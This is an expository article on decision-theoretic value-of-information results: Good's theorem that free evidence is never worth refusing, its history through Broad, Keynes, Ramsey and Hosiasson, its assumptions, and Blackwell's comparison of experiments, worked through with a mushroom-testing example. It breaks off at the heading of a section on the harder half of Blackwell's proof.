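# Value-of-Information Theorems and the Claim That Almost Any Goal Favors Knowledge

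## The puzzle of why more evidence is better, and the terms needed to state it

Value-of-information theorems are results in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, about when an agent does better to learn something before it acts. The best known comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that an agent who chooses by the standard rule never expects to do worse by looking at evidence, provided that looking uses up nothing it values. In the early 1950s, the American mathematician David Blackwell had worked out when one source of information is better than another for every decision-maker, whatever their goals. A later and looser claim is that almost any goal would give an agent a reason to acquire knowledge. Whether this follows from the theorems, as it seems to, depends on exactly how the terms are defined. The theorems themselves answer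 an older puzzle in the philosophy of probability, which is why more evidence is better.

### Two correct probabilities

A card drawn from an ordinary pack of fifty-two lies face down on a table. The probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 12/52, or 3/13. A closer look shows a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a court card, so the probability is now 1/5. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson used this example in 1931, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Both numbers are correct, 3/13 relative to the pack and 1/5 relative to the pack and the mark. Still, anyone betting on the card would rather use 1/5, and it is surprisingly hard to explain why. We can't say that 1/5 is closer to the truth, because 3/13 is closer if the card turns out to be a king.

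The British philosopher C. D. Broad had already encountered this difficulty in *Perception, Physics, and Reality* (1914). He imagined two people, A, who knows one relevant fact, and B, who knows that fact and one more. Both calculate the probability correctly. If a probability is always relative to what somebody knows, A's figure is already right for A and can't be improved. But everyone prefers B's figure, and A himself will want to know more before he feels confident. A bystander who had heard from both would side with B, but that explains only the bystander's preference, not why A wants to know more.

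Broad tentatively answered by appealing to causation. Suppose that every event that happens has probability 1 relative to some full set of relevant truths. Broad thought that a person who knows more of those truths is nearer to the full set and so will go wrong less often. But he recognized that learning another truth can make a prediction worse. For example, a man has taken poison, and his death is very likely. We then learn that he has also taken an emetic, and his death becomes unlikely, but he dies anyway. Someone who knew only about the poison would have made the better prediction. Broad still held that gathering more evidence is the most reasonable policy, much as it is reasonable to argue logically even though a valid argument from false premises can have a false conclusion. But his only reason for thinking such cases are the minority was that more knowledge brings a person nearer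 to the full set, and the poisoning case shows that a person can move nearer while the probability moves the wrong way.

B has more of what the economist John Maynard Keynes called "weight". *A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes 1921) distinguishes the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance between favorable and unfavorable evidence, from its weight, which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. Suppose one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is 1/2 from either urn, but it has more weight for the first. New relevant evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

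Keynes admitted that he could not settle why anyone should care about weight. He denied that a conclusion with more weight is more likely to be right, because a probability based on less evidence describes the relation between its premises and conclusion just as accurately. He set out the mathematician James Bernoulli's maxim that reasoners should take into account all the information they have, and John Locke's that they should get all the information they can. Locke's maxim needs a limit, because at some point further inquiry is no longer worth the trouble, but Keynes could find no evident principle for locating that point. Late in the book he asked whether, of two equal probabilities, we should prefer to act on the one that rests on more knowledge, a question he called "highly perplexing".

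Carnap (1947), in *On the Application of Inductive Logic*, turned Bernoulli's maxim into a rule, and referred to Keynes's discussion of it, as Taroni, Aitken and colleagues (2024) note in *The principle of total evidence reprised*. The rule, now usually called the requirement or principle of total evidence, is that anyone assigning a probability should consider all the information available. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, discussed an example of the kind of mistake it forbids, in which two inferences about how long a man named Jones will live each use only part of what we know about his age. Together, the premises imply that he is between fifty-five and sixty, which is more than either inference uses. Suppes also saw that the rule is demanding, because if Jones is a friend, nobody could write down everything they know about him.

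Taroni and colleagues use a murder trial in Venice as their running example. The court relied on a laboratory result that matched DNA on a necklace from the defendant's flat to the victim, although nobody could exclude contamination in the laboratory. Investigators had also found a fingermark in the victim's blood that was not the defendant's and shoe marks that fitted none of the defendant's shoes, and tests for the victim's blood on the defendant's belongings were negative. According to Taroni and colleagues, the court considered only the DNA result, although it already had the other evidence and could have weighed it at no extra expense.

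Carnap's rule does not include a reason for following it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he placed the rule in the methodology of induction, which governs how people apply inductive logic, rather than in the logic itself. The logic therefore assigns one probability given a little evidence and another given a lot, but does not determine which to use.

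The British philosopher A. J. Ayer pressed this point in 1957 against the view that the meanings of a hypothesis and a body of evidence are enough to fix the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. In his example, which Torsell sets out, someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him, and a different one given that fact together with many others about the race. If meanings fix both probabilities, both are permanently correct, and the theory gives no reason to base the bet on the second. Torsell calls the demand for such a reason the value of evidence problem. Taroni and colleagues credit Ayer with being the first to consider it, but Broad and Keynes did so decades earlier. The problem also arises for someone who thinks of probabilities as one person's degrees of belief, and who still has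 to explain why that person should find out the other facts about the race.

### States, acts and expected utility

Good avoided the difficulty by asking which policy serves the bettor better, rather than which probability is better. This is a question in decision theory, and he posed it in the framework that the American statistician Leonard Savage had published in 1954.

A decision problem in this framework has three ingredients. A *state* is a way the world may be that the agent does not control and is unsure about. An *act* is an option the agent can choose. An *outcome* is what results from an act and a state together, so an act amounts to a list of outcomes, one for each state. The agent assigns each state a probability and each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average utility of its outcomes across the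 possible states, weighted by the agent's probabilities. The standard rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

As Torsell explains, Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among a rich enough set of acts meet a few coherence conditions, then there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale of utilities, on which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility scale is fixed except for its zero point and unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so doubling every utility or adding five to each changes no choice. The probabilities are the agent's own, and two coherent agents may disagree about them.

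Keynes doubted the rule well before Savage gave it this footing. He complained that multiplying goods by their probabilities ignores weight, the amount of evidence behind a probability. He said it also ignores risk, because it makes an even chance of heaven or hell exactly as desirable as a guaranteed middling existence. A defender of Savage can reply about risk that utilities are derived from preferences among gambles, so if someone prefers the middling existence, its utility is more than halfway up from hell to heaven. But the defender must accept about weight that two bets with the same stakes and the same probability have the same expected utility, however much evidence lies behind each. If evidence is valuable on this approach, its value must come from its effect on later choices.

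### The mushroom

One small problem will serve from here on. A forager has found a mushroom that is edible with probability 0.7 and otherwise poisonous. She can eat it or leave it, with these utilities:

| | Edible (0.7) | Poisonous (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat it | +10 | −20 | 1 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eating has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and not eating has a utility of 0, so she eats if she must decide now. The choice is close, since she would be indifferent if the probability that the mushroom is edible were 2/3 instead of 0.7.

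Now suppose she can test it first. A test is called an *experiment*, a term for any source of information, described by the probability of each result in each state. This test gives the result "edible" for 80 percent of edible mushrooms and 20 percent of poisonous ones, and "poisonous" for the rest. The two results form a *partition*, meaning a set of possible results of which exactly one is true.

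To use a result, she needs a rule for revising her probabilities. The usual rule is *conditionalization*, which replaces each old probability with the old probability conditional on what she learned. The probability of A conditional on B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a die, which lands 1 with probability 1/3 given that it lands odd.

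Suppose the test comes back "poisonous". Of 1,000 mushrooms like hers, 700 are edible, and the test wrongly labels 140 of them poisonous. The other 300 are poisonous, and the test correctly identifies 240 of them. So 140 of the 380 mushrooms labeled poisonous are edible, and her new probability that hers is edible is 140/380, or about 0.37. The expected utility of eating it drops to about −8.9, so she leaves it alone.

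That result could be misleading. If hers is one of the 140, she misses a good meal that she would have eaten without the test. Her case is like that of Broad's poisoned man, with less at stake. Expected utility is an average taken before the test, and it includes both these cases and the ones in which the test saves her life.

The *value of information* is such an average: the expected utility of deciding after learning, minus the expected utility of deciding now. To work it out, take each possible result in turn, find the act that would be best after conditionalizing on it, and note that act's expected utility. Average these figures, weighting each by the probability of its result, and subtract the expected utility of the best act available without the test. In symbols, with E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible results and EU for expected utility:

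value of information = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a given Eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here maxₐ means the highest figure among the available acts. The forager does the whole calculation before the test, using the probabilities she has now.

The simplest case is a test that is never wrong. With it, she would eat the edible mushroom and leave the poisonous one, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Deciding now has an expected utility of 1, so a perfect test is worth 6. Taroni and colleagues call this the expected value of perfect information and describe it as the most that anyone should pay to learn the truth. It is not obvious from the definition whether a less reliable test could have a negative value, so that question needs a proof.

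### Three claims about evidence

The forager wants the test result only because she wants a safe meal. The meal is a *final goal*, something she wants for its own sake, while knowing what kind of mushroom she has is an *instrumental goal*, something she wants as a means. A mycologist might want that knowledge for its own sake. The value of information as defined above includes only how much knowledge helps with the choice at hand, so it leaves out the mycologist's curiosity unless the utilities include it.

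These terms make it possible to distinguish three claims that are easily confused. The first is that an agent should not refuse *free evidence*, meaning evidence that costs nothing to acquire and whose acquisition changes neither the available acts nor their outcomes. This is a cautious claim about what is rational, since it requires only that the evidence is never worth less than zero. It can still have uncomfortable consequences. In 1985 the statistician Dennis Lindley, whom Taroni and colleagues quote, inferred that cost should be the only reason for keeping evidence out of court, whereas English law did not let evidence of bad character count toward guilt. He did not call the law wrong, and allowed that the theory might have left out some material fact about trials.

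A further claim is that evidence is worth what one gives up to get it. This requires the value of the information to exceed the utility given up. The forager should take the perfect test if it is free, but not if she must give up 7 units of utility for it, since it is worth only 6 to her. Keynes's question about when to stop inquiring depends on this comparison, so a guarantee that free evidence does no harm would not answer it.

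The boldest of the three claims is that agents with almost any final goal will seek evidence. Later writers call knowledge a convergent instrumental goal, a means that serves many different ends. This claim is about many possible agents instead of one, and it predicts what they will do. Suppose someone finds the same mushroom and only wants to draw it. Her drawing will be the same whether the mushroom is edible or poisonous, so the test has no value to her. She has no reason to refuse the result if somebody reads it out, but she also has no reason to cross the room for it. So the fact that no goal gives an agent a reason to refuse free evidence does not show that most goals give it a reason to look for evidence. The prediction also requires that the facts an agent could discover usually bear on what it wants and are easy enough to find, and that agents act as the theory recommends.

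## The proof that free evidence is never worth refusing

Good's theorem establishes the cautious claim, that an agent should not refuse free evidence. The easiest way to see why is to count plans. Without the test, the forager has two: eat the mushroom or leave it. If she sees the result first she has four, because she can also eat only after the result "edible", or only after the result "poisonous". With the test that is right 80 percent of the time, the plans have these expected utilities:

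| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Eat it whatever the result | 1 |
| Leave it whatever the result | 0 |
| Eat it only if the result is "edible" | 4.4 |
| Eat it only if the result is "poisonous" | −3.4 |

The four plans include the original two, since she can look at the result and do what she would have done anyway. So the best of the four can't be worse than the best of the two. This is true whatever she wants, because different utilities would change how much each plan is worth but not which plans are available. It is also true of a bad test, although the best plan may then be to ignore the result. If she refuses the 80 percent test, she gives up a plan that she ranks above both of the plans she has left.

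The argument has a gap, because a plan is only useful if she will carry it out, and she will choose again after seeing the result. Good's proof closes the gap by assuming that she will also follow the expected-utility rule after the test. Whatever the result, the act she then chooses is the one the best plan assigned to it.

### Good's proof, line by line

Good published the proof in a three-page note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). It covers any finite number of acts, states and results. Write u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s. The value of choosing now is the highest expected utility among the acts:

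choosing now = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × u(a, s)

Exactly one of the results E₁, E₂ and so on will occur, so the probability of a state is the sum of its probabilities together with each result. For example, the forager's 0.7 for "edible" consists of 0.56 for an edible mushroom that tests as edible and 0.14 for an edible mushroom that tests as poisonous. Putting this sum in place of P(s) leaves the total unchanged and lets us group the terms by result:

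choosing now = maxₐ Σₖ g(a, k), where g(a, k) = Σₛ P(s and Eₖ) × u(a, s)

Here g(a, k) is the part of act a's expected utility that comes from the cases where the result is Eₖ.

If she learns the result first, her probability for s after Eₖ is P(s given Eₖ), so the average from the earlier definition is:

learning first = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s given Eₖ) × u(a, s)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(Eₖ) times P(s given Eₖ) is P(s and Eₖ). Moving the weight P(Eₖ) inside the maximum therefore gives:

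learning first = Σₖ maxₐ g(a, k)

Both formulas contain the same numbers, g(a, k). To find the value of choosing now, we add up each act's numbers and take the largest total. To find the value of learning first, we take the largest number for each result and then add. Let a* be the act that is best now. For every result k, the best act given that result is at least as good as a*, so maxₐ g(a, k) is at least g(a*, k). Adding up these inequalities over all the results proves the theorem that learning first is worth at least as much as choosing now.

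For the forager's 80 percent test, the numbers g(a, k) are:

| | Result "edible" | Result "poisonous" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat it | 4.4 | −3.4 | 1 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |

The entry 4.4, for instance, is 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20. Choosing now is worth the larger row total, 1. Learning first is worth 4.4, so the test is worth 3.4. This gain comes entirely from the second column, where she avoids an expected loss of 3.4 by leaving the mushroom alone. With a perfect test, the entries for eating would be 7 and −6, and avoiding the −6 would make the test worth 6.

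### When the value is exactly zero

Evidence has no value for a decision exactly when some single act is best after every possible result. If the forager's test were right only 51 percent of the time, the result "poisonous" would lower her probability that the mushroom is edible from 0.70 to about 0.69. That is still above 2/3, where she would be indifferent, so she would eat the mushroom anyway and the test would be worth nothing. The test starts to have value once it is right more than 7/13 of the time, or about 54 percent. Above that, a test that is right a fraction r of the time is worth 13r − 7.

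This condition is easy to state too loosely. In a compact version of the proof, the American philosopher Brian Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* (1990) says that learning is strictly better if the largest g(a, k) is not the same for all results. But with the 51 percent test those largest numbers are 0.63 and 0.37, which differ, and the test is still worthless. Torsell says that learning is strictly better unless the set of best acts is identical after every result, which fails when acts tie. A test that is right exactly 7/13 of the time leaves her indifferent after "poisonous" and makes her prefer eating after "edible". The sets of best acts differ, but eating belongs to both, so she gains nothing. These slips don't affect the theorem, but they matter to anyone using it to show that an agent has a reason to go and look. She has such a reason only if some possible result would make her present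 choice worse than another act.

The value is also an average calculated with the agent's own probabilities. The title of Good's second note, *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous* (1974), is therefore consistent with the theorem. Suppose a friend of the forager picked the mushroom and knows it is edible. If she eats it now, she gets 10. If she uses the 80 percent test, there is one chance in five that she will throw away a good mushroom, so the friend expects her to get only 8. Both have calculated correctly, even though he expects the test to do harm and she expects it to help. The theorem also doesn't require her probabilities to be accurate. If she is wrong about how reliable the test is, she will still value it at 3.4, and using it may leave her worse off.

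### The proof as a picture

We can make the same argument with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the probability p that the mushroom is edible, and the vertical axis shows expected utility. Leaving the mushroom gives a flat line at 0. Eating it gives a straight line that rises from −20 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1. The best act at each p is the one with the higher line, so its expected utility is 0 until p = 2/3 and then climbs to 10 at p = 1.

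This graph is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. The highest of several straight lines always forms a convex graph, however many acts there are. Evidence moves the agent to one of several points on the graph, and her expected value from looking first lies on the straight line between them. The 80 percent test takes the forager to about p = 0.90, where the best act is worth about 7.1, or to about p = 0.37, where it is worth 0. Before the test she gives these results probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, so the two values of p average 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 = 0.70, her starting probability. At p = 0.70, the line joining the two points has a height of 4.4, while the graph has a height of 1. The gap between these heights is the value of the test, and it can't be negative because the graph is convex.

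Skyrms draws a version with three acts. One is best if the first result occurs, another is best if the second does, and the third is best only for someone too unsure of the result to bet on either. An agent who has to decide before learning the result picks the third act, but she would switch to one of the others after learning either result. So evidence can be valuable even when both possible results would change the agent's choice.

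The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had drawn essentially this diagram in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages headed "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge". Torsell reports that Skyrms found them in the Ramsey archives in Cambridge in 1986, and that Ramsey apparently meant them as an answer to Keynes's question about weight. As Skyrms describes the manuscript, Ramsey's agent sets several "control variables", which she can adjust as finely as she likes, instead of choosing from a short list of acts. The best settings depend on whether an unknown proposition is true. Ramsey argued that the graph then bends upward everywhere, with no straight stretches.

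Under this assumption, any evidence that changes the agent's probability at all has positive value. The forager has only two acts, so a small change in her probability usually leaves her doing the same thing. Suppose instead that someone pays her to state a probability that the mushroom is edible, and fines her the square of her error. Her best answer is always her actual probability, so even the 51 percent test improves her answer slightly and is worth about 0.00007 to her. Whether weak evidence is worthless or worth very little can therefore depend on how finely an agent can adjust what she does.

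Ramsey also considered an agent who can't learn the unknown proposition itself, only another fact that bears on it. He marked on his graph the probabilities she would assign to the proposition if that fact turned out true and if it turned out false, then joined the two points with a straight line. The gain from learning the fact is the vertical gap beneath the line, which is positive unless the fact is irrelevant. The forager's test is an example, because a result of "poisonous" is only evidence of poison.

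### Hosiasson's bets

Ramsey died in January 1930 without publishing the note. In 1931, Hosiasson, whose marked-card example appeared above, published a related argument in *Why Do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?* She had spent the 1929–30 academic year in Cambridge, and in a footnote she thanked the philosopher Richard Braithwaite for letting her read a different manuscript of Ramsey's, "Truth and Probability".

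Torsell's argument concerns a long series of bets. She illustrates it with a bag of colored coins, in which red coins land heads with probability 0.8, blue coins with probability 0.3, and a coin of unknown color with probability 0.5, so 40 percent of the coins are red. Suppose a bettor must bet one unit on heads or tails, at even odds, on each of 100 flips. If she never sees the colors, every bet has an expected gain of zero. If she sees them, she bets on heads for red coins and tails for blue.

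Hosiasson first assumed that events happen exactly as often as their probabilities imply, so 32 of the 40 red coins land heads and 42 of the 60 blue coins land tails. The bettor who sees the colors gains 24 units on the red coins and 24 on the blue, while the other bettor breaks even. On this assumption, seeing the colors increases her actual winnings, not just her expected winnings.

But Hosiasson did not think that probabilities and frequencies have to match, so she gave another argument without that assumption. She compared only the sums of expected gains, which are 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 for the bettor who sees the colors and 0 for the one who doesn't. As in Good's lemma, the bettor who sees the colors can still make whatever bet is best without them, so she will only switch to a bet that she expects to do at least as well. Hosiasson still assumed that the colors turn up in the expected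 proportions, although Torsell can find no step in her argument that needs this assumption. He guesses that she included the frequency argument for readers who shared the view of Jan Łukasiewicz, an influential Warsaw logician, that probability is something close to a frequency.

Good's theorem is more general than Hosiasson's. It applies to a single decision as well as to a series of bets, allows any acts and utilities, and treats every probability as a degree of belief. But Hosiasson already had the central idea, and she wrote that it counts as an answer about knowledge "only from a pragmatistic point of view". The same is true of Good's theorem. Broad had asked why the better-informed person's probability is a better guide to what will happen, and both arguments show only that it is a better basis for choosing, by the chooser's own estimate.

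### From Savage to Good

Savage proved the theorem independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and his version covers more than the choice between looking and not looking. The second edition, Savage (1972), compares any two observations where the more detailed one determines what the less detailed one would have shown. The more detailed observation is never worth less. The two are worth the same exactly when, given the less detailed result, the extra detail can only move the agent along a straight stretch of the convex graph. The 51 percent test is worthless because both of its results leave the forager on the stretch where eating is best.

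Savage used this comparison to ask what data an agent can discard without loss. A summary of the data is *sufficient* if, once an agent knows the summary, she learns nothing more about the state from the details. Savage's exercises include a series of independent trials that each succeed or fail, where the number of successes is sufficient and their order doesn't matter. If the forager runs her 80 percent test twice and the errors are independent, one "edible" and one "poisonous" result return her probability to 0.7 in either order.

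He also showed that further observations of this kind never lower the value, though they can raise it by uneven amounts. Running the forager's test a second time raises its value only from 3.4 to 3.56, because after a split result she eats the mushroom, as she would have with no test. A third run breaks the tie and raises the value to about 4.65. Blackwell's theorem extends the comparison to pairs of observations in which neither determines the other.

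By the 1960s the result was in statistics textbooks. Good cited Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's treatment of the value of sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Lindley's *Introduction to Probability and Statistics* (1965), which stated part of the proof. The astronomer Ernst Öpik also claimed to have a mathematical argument that more information raises the expected gain from acting, according to a footnote that Torsell reports from the proceedings of the 1957 conference where Ayer posed his problem. Torsell could not find the argument in print.

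Good did not claim much originality for the mathematics. He thought his note was useful because it connected Carnap's principle of total evidence with the rule of maximizing expected utility. Ayer and the others in the discussion had missed this connection, which Good said had been "overlooked by seventeen distinguished philosophers of science".

### Evidence already in hand

An obvious objection to this connection is that Carnap's principle, and Ayer's question about it, concern evidence a person already has, whereas Good's theorem concerns evidence they could get. Someone could accept the theorem, collect every free observation, and then ignore half of them when calculating a probability.

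Good answered the objection by saying that the evidence a person has is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. The theorem therefore justifies looking at the record and using it "provided that the cost is negligible". A person should keep consulting the record until they have gone through all of it. This reply works well for the court in Venice, which had the fingermark and the shoe marks in its files. Before reading the files, a judge can ask what they might contain and what he would do in each case, and by the theorem he should expect to do at least as well by reading them as by leaving them unread.

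The reply fits less well when someone already knows the evidence, like the forager who has just seen the result "poisonous". But here the expected-utility rule is enough without the theorem. If she acts on her old probabilities, she will eat the mushroom, although leaving it has higher expected utility on her current ones. Ignoring known evidence means choosing by the old probabilities, and when expected utility is calculated with her current probabilities, that can never do better than choosing by the current ones.

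### Learning without certainty

The proof so far assumes that the agent becomes certain of one of the results, but people often learn something less definite. Suppose the forager's mushroom has either dark or pale gills, and is edible with probability 0.9 if they are dark and 0.3 if they are pale. She thinks it 2/3 likely that they are dark, so her probability that the mushroom is edible is again 0.7. It is dusk, and she can only glimpse the gills. She expects the glimpse to leave her either 90 percent or 20 percent confident that they are dark, but there may be no statement that captures exactly what she saw.

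The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, called *probability kinematics*. The glimpse changes her probabilities for dark and pale gills, but her probability of edibility given each color stays the same. If she ends up 90 percent confident of dark gills, her probability that the mushroom is edible becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If she ends up 20 percent confident, it becomes 0.42. Conditionalization is the special case where she becomes certain of one color.

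Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that free information of this uncertain kind never has negative expected utility either. As Skyrms explains the proof, Graves treats what the agent learns as a fact about herself: which probabilities she ends up with. She can consider these possibilities in advance even if she can't describe the glimpses that would produce them. Each possible set of later probabilities then takes the place of a result Eₖ, and Good's argument still holds. The forager thinks it 2/3 likely that she will end up at 0.84, where eating is worth 5.2, and 1/3 likely that she will end up at 0.42, where she leaves the mushroom alone. The glimpse is therefore worth 2/3 × 5.2 − 1, or about 2.5, compared with about 3.7 for a clear look at the gills.

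Ramsey may have been thinking along similar lines. Skyrms found that Ramsey had copied out a passage from an 1851 article by W. F. Donkin that partly anticipates Jeffrey's rule. The case in Ramsey's note where a second fact bears on the unknown proposition has the same structure.

Skyrms extended the theorem further by dropping the assumption that there is any set of propositions, like dark and pale gills, through which the change has to pass. It can even come from thinking alone, as when somebody works on a problem and suddenly sees the answer. The convex graph is still there, and the proof needs only one condition on how the agent now regards her later probabilities. Skyrms calls it condition M:

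P(A, given that my later probabilities are Q) = Q(A)

In other words, if she supposes that she will end up with certain probabilities, she already agrees with them on that supposition. This holds automatically when an agent conditionalizes on a partition. In other cases, it expresses her trust that the coming change in her probabilities will come from learning. Averaging over the possible later probabilities shows that her present probability equals the one she expects to have later. For the glimpse, 2/3 × 0.84 + 1/3 × 0.42 = 0.70.

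An unchanged average is not enough to satisfy the condition, although people sometimes describe the condition by this consequence alone. Suppose a hypnotist will toss a coin and then raise the forager's probability to 0.9 if it lands heads, or lower it to 0.5 if it lands tails. The average is still 0.7. But the coin has nothing to do with the mushroom, so her present probability that the mushroom is edible, given that she will end up at 0.9, is also 0.7. After heads she will eat it, which by her present probabilities is worth 1, and after tails she will leave it, which is worth 0. She should expect 0.5 from the session, less than the 1 she expects from deciding now, so she should refuse the session even though it is free.

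An agent whose expectations violate condition M also exposes herself to a guaranteed loss, as Skyrms explains with credit to Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen. Someone could pay the forager 0.7 today for a ticket that pays 1 if the mushroom is edible, with the sale cancelled if the coin lands tails. After heads, he sells the ticket back to her for 0.9, so she loses 0.2. After tails, she loses nothing. If he also lets her bet 0.1 on heads before the toss, at even odds she considers fair, she ends up 0.1 down whichever way the coin lands. He doesn't need to know anything she doesn't. Skyrms points out that when only finitely many later probabilities are possible, an agent is safe from such schemes if and only if she satisfies condition M.

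The condition is also necessary to guarantee that free learning does no harm. Suppose the forager's only choice will be whether to buy a similar ticket for 0.8, again with the deal off after tails. Today she would decline, because given heads the ticket is worth 0.7 to her, but after heads she would buy it. So she now expects the session to leave her worse off. Any other violation of the condition gives the same result if the ticket's price lies between her two probabilities. Torsell lists Simon Huttegger's *Learning Experiences and the Value of Knowledge* (2014), along with the work of Graves and Skyrms, as a notable contribution to the study of more general kinds of learning.

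### What the proof assumes

Skyrms made several of the theorem's assumptions explicit while defending it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, lists others in the course of arguing that the theorem is false as people usually state it. Together with those in Good's own setup, they are:

1. The agent has one definite probability for each state and one definite utility for each outcome, and she ranks acts by expected utility both before and after learning.
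2. The probabilities in that calculation are not conditional on the act. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in Jeffrey's own decision theory, where an agent treats her choice of an act as evidence about which state she is in.
3. Acquiring the evidence costs nothing, and afterward the same acts are available with the same outcomes. Skyrms's example of a violation is a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure.
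4. Looking does not affect which state is actual, and that includes what other people do.
5. The agent's utilities stay the same. What she learns may change which act she prefers, but not how much she wants each outcome.
6. The possible results form a partition, and each one describes everything that the agent would learn. Schwarz objects that this is never true in realistic cases, because somebody who learns a fact also learns that she now knows it.
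7. The agent will conditionalize on the result. In the more general versions, she needs only to satisfy condition M.
8. She is certain in advance that she will revise her probabilities in this way and then choose the best act. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that there are good reasons to be uncertain about this, and that an agent who is uncertain can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant evidence.
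9. The learning comes to an end and she then makes a choice. Skyrms imagines a person who can always get more free information and can always put off deciding. If she accepts every offer, she will never act at all.

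## Blackwell's theorem: which information every decision-maker prefers

Good's theorem compares looking with not looking, but an agent often has to choose where to look as well. Suppose the forager can test her mushroom by either of two methods but has only enough of it for one. She can work out the value of each test from her own probabilities and utilities, and choose the more valuable one. Someone writing a field guide can't do this for readers, because he doesn't know how much each of them fears poison or enjoys mushrooms. He needs to know whether one test is the better choice for all of them, and Blackwell found the exact condition under which it is.

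### A question about reconnaissance

The question came out of military research at RAND, an organization that advised the United States Air Force. In *A Tactical Reconnaissance Model* (1949), Lloyd Shapley studied whether to scout before a single bombing mission against a target of uncertain worth. Good scouting prevents sending a large force against a worthless target or too small a force against a valuable one. Shapley also worked with two other mathematicians, H. F. Bohnenblust and Seymour Sherman, on how to compare ways of scouting. Blackwell, who spent several months at RAND, told the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1984 that their paper, "Comparison of reconnaissances", was secret because it arose from a question somebody had put to them (*A Conversation with David Blackwell*).

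Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took over their definition. Any plan for using a test has an expected utility in each state. If the forager uses the 80 percent test and eats only after "edible", her expected utility is 8 if the mushroom is edible and −4 if it is poisonous. With a 60 percent test, the same plan gives 6 and −8. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, for every set of acts, any such list of numbers that someone can get with the second experiment is also available with the first. (Blackwell wrote in terms of losses instead of utilities, and allowed people to choose between plans at random.)

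This definition leaves out the probabilities of the states, which suited Blackwell's views at the time. Around 1950 an economist at RAND asked him how to estimate the probability of a major war within five years, and Blackwell replied that the question made no sense for an event that could not be repeated. Savage talked him out of this view a couple of weeks later. The theorem holds on either view, because if one experiment can match another state by state, it can match it for any agent, whatever probabilities that agent gives the states.

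### Adding noise

Blackwell recognized that the comparison was related to the idea of a sufficient summary. The theorem is easiest to state when there are finitely many states and experimental results. In *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, Börgers (2023) writes an experiment as a table with a row for each state and a column for each result, where each entry is the probability of that result in that state. Each row adds up to 1, so the table is a *stochastic matrix*.

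Take two experiments with tables X and Y. The second is a *garbling* of the first if some stochastic matrix M satisfies

XM = Y

M has a row for each result of X and a column for each result of Y. Someone who sees a result of X can scramble it by reporting each result of Y with the probability listed in that row. These probabilities must be the same in every state, because the person doing the scrambling doesn't know the state.

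Blackwell's theorem is that Y is a garbling of X exactly when every expected-utility maximizer does at least as well with X as with Y, whatever the acts, the utilities and the probabilities of the states. The resulting ranking of experiments is called the *Blackwell order*.

For example, the forager can turn her 80 percent test into a 60 percent test by rolling a die and reversing the result if she rolls a 1 or a 2. With a semicolon between rows, the calculation is:

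[0.8, 0.2; 0.2, 0.8] × [2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3] = [0.6, 0.4; 0.4, 0.6]

The first entry, for instance, is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, because an edible mushroom now gets the report "edible" if the test was right and she left the result alone, or if the test was wrong and she reversed it.

One half of the theorem follows at once. Anyone with the 80 percent test and a die can carry out any plan based on the 60 percent test and get the same expected utility in each state. So the 80 percent test can't be worth less to anyone. It will usually be worth more, because they can also act on its result without rolling the die. At the forager's utilities, the 60 percent test is worth 0.8 and the 80 percent test 3.4.

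She can't turn the 60 percent test into the 80 percent test. The only table M that would do so is [2, −1; −1, 2], and its entries can't be probabilities because they don't lie between 0 and 1.

The 60 percent test could be a different chemical test from a different laboratory, with independent errors, rather than a scrambled copy of the 80 percent test, because the order depends only on how probable each result is in each state. The order therefore determines which test to take if she can take only one, but a lower-ranked test may still be useful to someone who already has the higher-ranked one. Suppose poison would lower the forager's utility by 70 instead of 20. With the 80 percent test alone, she eats if the result is "edible", for an expected utility of 1.4. If she can add an independent 60 percent test, she eats only when both results are "edible", and her expected utility rises to 1.68.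 Börgers defines redundancy separately, as the case where having both experiments is no better than having the first alone.

Good's theorem is the special case in which Y is uninformative, meaning that each result has the same probability in every state. An example is tossing a coin to decide whether to call out "edible" or "poisonous". Anyone with a real test can ignore it and toss a coin, so an uninformative test is a garbling of every experiment, and every experiment is worth at least as much as none. In Savage's comparison, another special case, a more detailed observation determines a less detailed one. M then contains only zeros and ones, because scrambling just merges some of the results.

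### The harder half of the proof

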